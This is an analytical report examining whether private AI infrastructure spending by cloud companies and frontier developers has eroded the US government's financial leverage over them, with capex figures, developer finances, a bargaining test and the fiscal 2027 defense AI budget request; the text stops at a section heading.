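# Whether private AI spending weakens the US government's financial leverage over AI developers

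## The argument and what financial leverage means

The US government paid for much of the early development of nuclear energy, space flight and the internet. By contrast, US cloud companies now spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centers and chips, far more than Congress has ever appropriated for AI. The companies that train the most advanced models raise their capital largely from those cloud companies and other private investors. One possible conclusion is that the government has lost the influence that public money once gave it, and must now rely on its powers over permits, electricity, contracts and the law. The opposite view is that the government already has great power over the industry but uses it for other ends. The disagreement is partly about figures, but also about how a payment changes what a company does and what it would mean to control an AI company.

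### The companies, Congress and the agencies

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alphabet is both, since it owns DeepMind. Most of the money at issue is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips rather than on running costs such as salaries. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, estimates that major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

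Federal money starts with an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a set sum for a stated purpose. In practice, most spending bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Reconciliation, a special budget procedure, lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, and the executive branch has used it to request one-time defense money. Within Congress's limits, agencies decide whom to pay and on what terms. The Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy matter most here. The Congressional Research Service lists deals by all three with private firms that involve equity, loans, revenue sharing or voting rights, many of them in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing. Direct federal spending on AI research is small compared with private budgets. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a figure of roughly $3.3 billion for non-defense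 research in fiscal 2025.

Hyperscalers and frontier developers depend on each other for capital, computing power and customers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, used the agency's power to demand internal documents in examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes deals in which the cloud company receives equity and a share of revenue, and the developer agrees to spend a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. The staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it may reduce the investor's potential losses. Some of the deals also gave the cloud company consultation rights or exclusive treatment.

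The sums have become much larger since that study. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip designer Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI signed a strategic partnership with Amazon and a computing deal with Nvidia at the same time, so two of the three investors were also its suppliers.

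### Funding, owning and controlling

Investors can fund a company without owning all of it, and even a large stake may not give them control. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 illustrates both points. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, found from the company's prospectus that Amazon and Google had together invested roughly $51 billion. In return, they held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, worth about $308 billion at the listing price. None of those shares carries a vote. The seven founders control Anthropic because a company they set up holds one special share.

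Amazon and Google can still influence Anthropic, but mostly as its suppliers and distributors. A supplier that can delay a developer's chips has bargaining power even if it owns none of the developer's stock. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these partners may put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers, ahead of Anthropic's. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

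Leverage is the ability to change a company's decision by giving, withholding or threatening something. Financial leverage works through money the government pays, lends, guarantees or forgoes (as with a tax break), rather than through legal orders. Control is the power to decide what a developer trains, releases or refuses to do. A government could own a tenth of a developer and collect dividends without having any say over its models, while a regulator that can block a model's release has some control without owning any of the company.

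Control in this sense can also be partial. Officials might win a veto over one kind of release while the company decides everything else, and most realistic proposals ask for something like this. The word "nationalizing," when applied to AI companies, can obscure as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. It could mean that a state buys shares but leaves the managers alone, or that it takes over important decisions but leaves the shareholders in place.

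### The erosion argument

The erosion argument is the claim that private spending has outgrown federal money so far that funding can no longer buy control. Its parts turn up in speeches, essays and commentary, usually a few at a time. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Private AI spending far exceeds any sum the federal government could plausibly provide.
2. A payer's influence over a company depends on its share of the company's funding.
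3. The government has no other financial instrument that matters.
4. So federal funding cannot buy control over frontier developers.
5. Permits, electricity, contracts and legal force do not depend on appropriations.
6. So the government's leverage must come from them.

The nearest thing to a full statement is an essay by two former White House officials, Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*. They observe that capital markets now fund AI "at scales that would historically have required government resources", which is step 1. They go on to argue that further progress depends on things only the government can provide or facilitate, namely energy for data centers, a supply of foreign talent, and defense against sophisticated espionage. That comes close to steps 5 and 6, with two differences. Buchanan and Collins want a bargain in which each side helps the other, so they present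 these resources as things to offer and say little about withholding them. They also think the government needs the companies' help to bring AI into national security work, so the dependence runs both ways. (Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which would benefit from such help.)

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave official backing to the link between funding and influence in step 2. In a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said that many of the technological leaps of the past 80 years came out of public research, public funding and public procurement, and that the government took "an early and critical role" in shaping them. Most recent progress in AI did not happen that way. Three months later, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025),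 he described AI as in the hands of private companies "with the power of nation-states". In the speech, he still called the government fully capable of managing the tension between supporting these companies and guarding against the risks of their technology, and he was glad that taxpayers did not have to meet the whole cost of training.

The later steps appear most clearly in commentary on the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* compared Anthropic's $200 million defense contract with its projected revenue of $18 billion that year, and concluded that the company could easily afford to walk away. Fortune (2026) also reported the contract as roughly 1% of annual revenue. According to Understanding AI, the Pentagon's leverage came from its threat to designate Anthropic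 a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from defense systems and from contractors' work on them.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expected the opposite of step 1. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he wrote that a single trillion-dollar computing cluster would probably be too expensive for companies and would need a state effort. If so, developers would eventually have to ask governments for money. Private spending has since climbed quickly, and the Congressional Research Service cites a projection of close to $600 billion in the United States for 2026. That total covers many companies and sites, so it does not show whether one company could finance a trillion-dollar cluster, but it makes a shortage of private capital look less likely than it did in 2024. Belfield also proposed that only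 developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to accumulate the advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. This proposal resembles step 6 but does not rely on step 1.

The government's recent behavior gives reason to doubt step 3. The Congressional Research Service describes loans, equity stakes and revenue-sharing deals, all of which are financial instruments other than research grants. Deals that worked in critical minerals may not work with companies worth more than a trillion dollars, but the argument omits such deals and so gives no reason to rule them out.

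Step 5 misclassifies contracts. An agency buys AI services with appropriated money, which gives it financial leverage as defined above if the company wants the sale. An order that bars a company from other firms' defense work is different, because it costs the agency little to issue and harms the company through lost private business. Legal force can also be partly financial. The Defense Production Act is a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard points out that officials have usually used it by making otherwise unprofitable work profitable for companies. jhallard also thinks that a law built around steel, ships and aluminum fits a frontier developer poorly. That is a reason for caution about step 6, since a power that doesn't depend on appropriations may still fail to give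 the government control.

The research institute Data & Society (2026) disputes the whole idea that the state has been weakened. It says the federal government is already using "extraordinary power" over the AI industry, through presidential deals with individual companies and aggressive trade policy, and argues that a later administration should redirect that power toward workers and communities. This account is compatible with step 6, since much of the power it describes does not depend on appropriations. But it counts against any version of the argument that treats the size of private investment as proof that the government has lost its power over the industry.

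### A bargaining test

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and a simple test shows why that step needs checking. The test is for illustration. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real developer, and even the developers would have to guess at them.

Suppose an agency offers a developer money on one condition, that officials may review each new model for 60 days before release. The developer has an outside option, meaning the best it can do if it reaches no deal. Here that is the next best source of money. The payment buys the condition only if

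*gain from the government's money − gain from the next best source > cost of the condition.*

A threat needs a different comparison. The agency offers nothing and promises to do some harm if the developer refuses. The developer gives in only if

*size of the loss × probability of the loss > cost of the condition.*

Besides delayed sales, the cost of the condition includes any expected loss of reputation or staff, which is large for some companies. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic's standing as the most safety-focused developer has helped it recruit leading researchers, and that its chief executive was under internal pressure to hold firm. If a company's leaders would refuse on principle at any price, the cost is in effect unlimited.

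In an invented example of a payment, a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a data center, which it expects to earn $1.5 billion a year before interest. Private lenders charge 8%, or $800 million a year. The government charges 5%, or $500 million a year, but requires the 60-day review, which the developer thinks will reduce its profit by $450 million a year. The government loan would save it $300 million a year in interest, less than it expects to lose from the review, so it borrows privately and there is no review.

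Now suppose private lenders grow nervous and ask 11%, while the government's offer stays the same. The saving from the government's loan rises to $600 million a year, and the developer accepts the loan along with the review. If no private lender will fund the project, the same government loan is worth the data center's entire profit after interest, $1 billion a year, and the review is well worth accepting.

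The government could also seek the same review from the same developer with a threat instead of a loan. Suppose it threatens to bar federal contractors from using the developer's products in their work, which would cost the developer $3 billion a year in profit. The developer's lawyers estimate a 10% chance that the government will issue the order and defend it successfully in court. The expected loss is then $300 million a year, and the developer refuses the review. If the lawyers raise their estimate to 20%, the expected loss is $600 million a year, and the developer agrees.

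The relevant probability is how much refusing raises the risk of punishment. A company that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. The probability also falls if carrying out the threat would hurt the government. Understanding AI suggested it might in the Anthropic case, because some contractors could drop the Pentagon as a customer rather than give up a leading AI supplier.

### Total spending and the outside option

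Neither comparison uses the developer's total capital expenditure, so the government's share of that total does not determine whether its offer secures the review. If the developer spends $20 billion in the year of the loan, the government's $10 billion is half of the total, but it still fails to secure the review when private lenders ask 8%. A grant of $500 million a year would be only 2.5% of the total, but it would succeed because private investors do not give money away, so the developer would gain the whole $500 million. Both results would be the same if the developer spent $200 billion.

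High total spending on AI is a sign that a developer that turns down a federal offer can probably find the money elsewhere. Investors were funding AI heavily in late 2026. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's listing would raise $81.3 billion, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a large private round in the same month. When developers can raise this much privately, a federal offer has to be very generous to give the government much influence over them.

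The signal is unreliable, however, because high spending can also mean heavy obligations. Anthropic owes its two main cloud suppliers more than $230 billion over the coming decade regardless of use, and a company with such large fixed bills would have a great deal to lose if investors withdrew. Much of what companies have already spent on AI is also sunk, meaning they cannot recover it by leaving or stopping. The Congressional Research Service points out that past technology booms, from canals and railways to the dot-com companies, often came with excessive investment and then a market correction. In a correction, companies' outside option gets worse, and a federal loan that nobody wanted the year before could secure real concessions even if Congress had not appropriated more money.

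So step 2 needs support other than the size of private budgets. The history Sullivan cited is the obvious place to look, but we can't tell from it whether the government's influence came from its large share of funding or from companies' poor outside options, because the two occurred together. The government paid for a large share of nuclear and space technology, and it shaped both. Buchanan and Collins mention that neither technology had immediate commercial applications. Companies that worked on them therefore had few other customers.

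A better case would be a large funder dealing with a company that has good alternatives. Amazon and Google are close to that position with Anthropic, and they have no votes. This is weak evidence, since investors who mainly want returns and cloud sales may never have pressed for a say over which models the company trains or releases. Still, it suggests that an agency wanting a veto over releases in return for its money would have to offer better terms than private investors, who have supplied tens of billions of dollars without votes. Those terms would have to be good enough to compensate the company for the veto.

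## What companies spend on AI and where the money comes from

Step 1 of the erosion argument is that private AI spending far exceeds any plausible federal sum. The usual evidence is the capital expenditure of a few large cloud companies. They publish their spending every quarter, so the totals are fairly reliable. However, the totals cover much more than frontier AI, and these companies have very different finances from OpenAI or Anthropic.

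### Hyperscaler spending from 2020 to 2027

Companies record the full price of a long-lived asset as capital expenditure when they acquire it, but spread that cost over the asset's expected life when they calculate profit. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it on computing infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for about six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. One year's spending therefore pays for computing power that will still be running several years later.

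Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their earnings releases.

| Year | Combined capital expenditure of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about $95 billion |
| 2021 | about $130 billion |
| 2022 | about $150 billion |
| 2023 | about $150 billion |
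| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |

Spending was flat between 2022 and 2023, then rose almost fivefold in three years. The table slightly overstates the growth because the figures before 2024 leave out most equipment the companies acquired through long leases. The figures up to 2025 are rounded from the companies' own financial reports.

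The companies raised their plans for 2026 during the year, mostly between January and July.

| Month of guidance | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion |

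Microsoft's cut in October doesn't seem to reflect weaker demand. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they can meet their guidance by spending about as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third.

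Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly", but the guidance includes no figures. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. That is one analyst's forecast, and companies can still cancel or delay some of their planned spending.

Other totals for 2026 include about $725 billion, $777 billion and $957 billion. The lowest fits the October guidance for the four companies. The other two are above the top of that guidance, so they must include more companies or be based on higher spending than the companies expect. Adding Oracle, which spends far less than any of the four, could explain a gap of around $50 billion, but a gap of more than $200 billion would take many more spenders, such as specialist cloud firms and the Chinese groups Alibaba, Tencent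 and ByteDance. Chinese spending belongs in a global total but should not count here, because it does little to give American developers an alternative to federal money.

The four-company total also leaves out some American money that should count. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed between May and October 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029, according to Anthropic's prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips involved.

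### How much of this pays for frontier AI

The guidance covers each company's spending worldwide and across all its businesses. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In the third quarter, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division and more than a third went elsewhere. The cloud division also runs databases, websites and other ordinary business software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who buy AI services tend to buy more of these older services, which makes it hard to separate AI spending from other cloud spending.

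Spending abroad is also hard to separate out. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection of close to $600 billion in spending in the United States in 2026, well below the four companies' worldwide guidance. The gap is not a reliable estimate of foreign spending, because the two figures may cover different companies and kinds of spending.

Rising prices can also push up the totals without adding capacity. If memory chips cost twice as much, a data center costs more but computes no faster. Developers that need computing power quickly can also pay more for the same amount. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended prospectus that Anthropic paid $5.0 billion in the third quarter for computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under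 multi-year contracts.

Much of the new capacity is used to answer users' requests, known as inference, rather than to train new models. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse is very compute-intensive to run and that it hopes to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Inference earns revenue as it runs. A government that wanted to influence which models a company trains would not need to match the company's spending on inference.

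In other respects, capital expenditure understates the companies' commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta owns only 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so its partners bear most of the construction cost. Meta will pay to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Adding developers' computing bills to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because the developers' payments help cover the cost of the same machines.

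### What a frontier model costs to develop

Training a frontier model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Researchers measure the computation used for training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

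In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the figure includes post-training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One commenter pointed out that the company's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

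A rough calculation turns this into dollars. Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, and that it rents for $2 an hour. Then

*10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours,*

and the run costs about $140 million. Both assumptions are only illustrative. Newer chips do more work per dollar, while chips in short supply rent for more. A model ten times as large would cost about $1.4 billion on the same assumptions. The result is broadly in line with what Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison about an earlier model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and fell short of 10²⁶ operations, according to Willison (2025), although the company expected later models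 to be much bigger.

A training run is only a small part of a developer's computing bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. That quarter's spending would pay for about 70 training runs at $140 million each. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's growth rate at about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI.

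The rest goes to serving customers, experiments, abandoned training runs, and any models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. Companies did not have enough computing power to scale up pretraining while also serving users and running the experiments that make new models more efficient. OpenAI was also under market pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025, so it could not wait for a much larger pretraining run.

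Anthropic's accounts also give a rough upper limit on its staff costs. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies operating costs of about $17.5 billion. Subtracting nearly $10 billion for computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program leaves about $5.5 billion for salaries, sales, offices and everything else. This is approximate, since Epoch AI's computing figure may include items that the accounts treat differently, but it suggests that Anthropic spends considerably more on computing than on staff.

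Step 1 is complicated by the fact that a training run costs much less than operating an AI developer. The government could pay for a run of this size, since even its non-defense AI research budget is about $3.3 billion a year. But a company that already has the staff, experimental results and chips has little need for $140 million, and an agency that had the money without them could not produce a comparable model.

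Money also seems to explain less of recent progress than the spending totals suggest. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. That account comes from *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so OpenAI and Google may need more computing power for a similar model, though most developers keep such figures secret. Computing power still matters because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

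### Companies with cash and companies that need it

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for most of their building with cash from their other businesses. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the following year, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year.

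A company with negative free cash flow must use up savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate. That doesn't mean it is in trouble. Amazon's cloud revenue was growing at almost 40% a year, and Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." But by late 2026, most of the hyperscalers had to pay attention to outside lenders and shareholders, whom they could largely ignore in 2024.

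OpenAI has depended on outside money for much longer. Its 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI has grown since then, but its costs still exceed its revenue. In November 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter.

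Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third, when its revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Over nine months its revenue was $33.2 billion, nearly double the $18 billion that commentators on the Pentagon dispute had projected for the whole year, so the $200 million defense contract is an even smaller share of its revenue than it looked at the time.

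The developers' net losses are much larger than their operating losses and are a worse guide to how much cash they need. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million. *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026) attributes most of the net loss to an accounting charge. OpenAI's net loss in 2025 was $60.4 billion, almost three times its operating loss.

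Future commitments are a greater risk for both companies. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. OpenAI's computing commitments were about $750 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Some deals can be ended early. Under the first agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, either side could withdraw with 90 days' notice (Your AI Reference, 2026). Other deals, including the commitments to Google and Amazon, are hard to leave.

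### Investors, lenders and the fall in AI shares

Private investors have so far covered these gaps. OpenAI's early 2026 funding round was announced at $110 billion and had grown to $122 billion by March, valuing the company at $852 billion. By November, investors were paying a price that valued it at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, six months before it listed its shares.

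The underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, which increased the offering from about $81 billion to $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. According to Anthropic (2026), AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC together bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale.

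All seven make chips or sell computing power, so they gain when Anthropic builds more. FTC staff described this "circular spending" in the earlier cloud partnerships, and it now extends to chipmakers. The private sale is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic's profits than the public offering was, because a supplier may accept a poor return on shares if it sells more chips.

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the two sales. Without revenue, that would cover almost three years of computing at the third quarter's rate, or a little over a year if computing costs keep growing fourfold annually. The money should last much longer than that because revenue nearly covered the company's costs in the third quarter, but it would run down quickly if revenue stopped growing and the commitments stayed in place.

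Companies have increased their borrowing, and their use of arrangements that resemble it, alongside share sales. In June, Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta's leases in Louisiana and Texas work much like loans. Forlini found in the prospectus that Anthropic has lined up as much as $42 billion of financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic is also starting to rent data centers that partners will build and manage, under five-year leases costing $125.2 billion.

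Shareholders became less comfortable with AI spending in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on October 29, the worst day in the company's history, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Investors were worried partly about AI spending and partly about slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon fell by about 7% after its own results, while Microsoft rose by about 4%. The decline then spread, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

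Anthropic went public during this decline. It priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The shares rose by 17%, The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Investors were becoming choosier about AI companies, but a leading developer could still raise more than $100 billion within days. This supports the view in another Epoch AI analysis, Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

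It is less clear that a weaker developer could do the same, or that Anthropic could do it again after a longer decline. Developers rely on the hyperscalers and chipmakers to provide computing power and credit and to buy some of the shares they sell. If falling share prices and negative cash flow forced those companies to cut back, a developer could lose several of these kinds of support at once, and so lose its good outside option.

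## What Congress could plausibly appropriate

Step 1 of the erosion argument depends on federal money as well as private money. Congress can legally appropriate almost any amount, so politics and precedent determine what it could plausibly provide. Three benchmarks cover most of the range. The lowest is the funding Congress has already enacted for AI. The next is the defense budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. That request included a large new AI infrastructure program. The highest is a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

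The table compares these sums with two private figures. The combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is about $730 billion at the midpoint of their guidance. Anthropic's computing bill is about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

| Federal benchmark | Amount | Share of the four companies' 2026 capital expenditure | How long it would pay Anthropic's computing bill |
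|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted: non-defense AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.5% | 1 month |
| Requested: "sovereign AI arsenal", fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 6% | 14 months |
| Requested: all AI and joint command systems, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | 8% | 18 months |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%) | $122 billion a year | 17% | 3 years |
| Apollo-era peak share of GDP (0.8%) | $244 billion a year | 33% | 6 years |

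The enacted figure is too low because it leaves out defense. Defense AI spending is hard to total because much of it has no budget line of its own. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), military commands pay for most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs. But even if the Pentagon spent ten times as much on AI as the civilian research agencies, the federal total would be about $36 billion, or 5% of what the four companies plan to spend.

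The historical figures come from an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) applies each project's share of GDP in its most expensive year to the 2025 US economy. The Apollo share covers NASA's whole budget, so it overstates the cost of the moon program. The economy has grown since 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its 2027 defense bill of $1.07 trillion at 3.22% of GDP, which implies GDP of about $33 trillion. In an economy of that size, the two peaks would be about $133 billion and $267 billion.

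So step 1 holds for the industry as a whole, because even an Apollo-sized program would equal only about a third of what four companies plan to spend in one year. But the last column shows that a single frontier developer costs far less, and the administration has already asked Congress for about that much.

### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026, the Defense Department asked for $1.45 trillion, with $1.1 trillion in the regular annual budget and $350 billion in a separate reconciliation bill. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that $58.5 billion of the request was for AI and joint command and control, meaning systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. That includes $46 billion for the sovereign AI arsenal. The rest is for systems such as Maven, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and identify targets.

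Other accounts give the arsenal as $4.2 billion or $29.5 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treats a procurement line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure as the entire program. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" at $29.5 billion. An attachment to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that both are parts of the same request:

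*$29.5 billion for equipment (Office of the Secretary of Defense) + $4.2 billion for equipment (Defense Information Systems Agency) + $12.3 billion for operations (Defense Information Systems Agency) = $46.0 billion.*

The $46 billion would also cover more than one year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it a "multi-year mandatory investment" in *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. If spent evenly over three years, it would come to about $15 billion a year, or 2% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

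The budget groups drones with AI. Its section on "next generation technology and autonomy" comes to $102.5 billion, but $53.6 billion of that is for a drone initiative called Drone Dominance. The initiative's largest parts are $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Another $4.5 billion is for software that lets autonomous systems work together, which could count as AI but would do little to help the government train a frontier model. The remaining $48.9 billion in the section is for AI and consists of the arsenal, $2.4 billion for a largely classified program and $500 million for projects to speed up the department's use of AI.

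Most of the arsenal would be computing power. The Department of War said it had been buying chips in scattered clusters, which it called inefficient and unsustainable. It proposed regional computing centers inside and outside the United States, a central facility for training models, and container-sized systems that troops could take into the field. The department also wanted to invest in facilities that contractors would own and run, so Defence Blog's definition of "sovereign" as computing power that the government owns and controls outright fits only part of the plan. The department did not describe a federal organization that would develop a frontier model.

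### How a request becomes usable money

A president's budget request has no legal force. Defense programs normally go through two kinds of legislation. The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and recommends amounts, but it provides no funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains. An appropriations act then lets officials obligate money, or legally commit it, by signing contracts. The Treasury pays as the contractors do the work.

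Budget officials call money from appropriations acts discretionary and money from other laws mandatory. Reconciliation bills provide mandatory money. The armed services committees write the defense portion of these bills on instructions from the budget committees, so the appropriations committees lose their usual role. In 2025, Congress used reconciliation to give national defense about $152 billion, mostly for weapons. It did not publish the usual report linking each sum to a budget line. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department wanted mandatory money in 2027 to fund one-time increases and to have more flexibility over when to commit the money.

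That reasoning applies to part of the AI arsenal. A data center is a large initial purchase, but its chips need power and staff every year and replacement after several years. More than a quarter of the $46 billion was for operations.

The bigger weakness was that the administration requested all of the AI arsenal's funding through reconciliation. Golden Dome (a planned national missile defense system) and the Pentagon's drone group also relied heavily on reconciliation, but they had at least $400 million and $1 billion, respectively, in the regular request. If the reconciliation bill failed, those two programs would still have a budget that Congress could increase, while the AI arsenal would have no funding.

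The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes two other criticisms of funding programs through reconciliation. When Congress has not passed appropriations by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's funding but does not cover programs funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon had also obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress provided them. The committee has an interest in criticizing reconciliation, which takes decisions away from it, but the obligation rate is a matter of record.

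Golden Dome shows that one-time money can keep a program going once an agency has it. In November 2026, while the government was operating under a continuing resolution, the program's deputy director said work was still moving ahead on reconciliation money from fiscal 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The AI arsenal had no earlier money to use, since its procurement line was empty in fiscal 2025 and 2026.

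### What the House and Senate did with it

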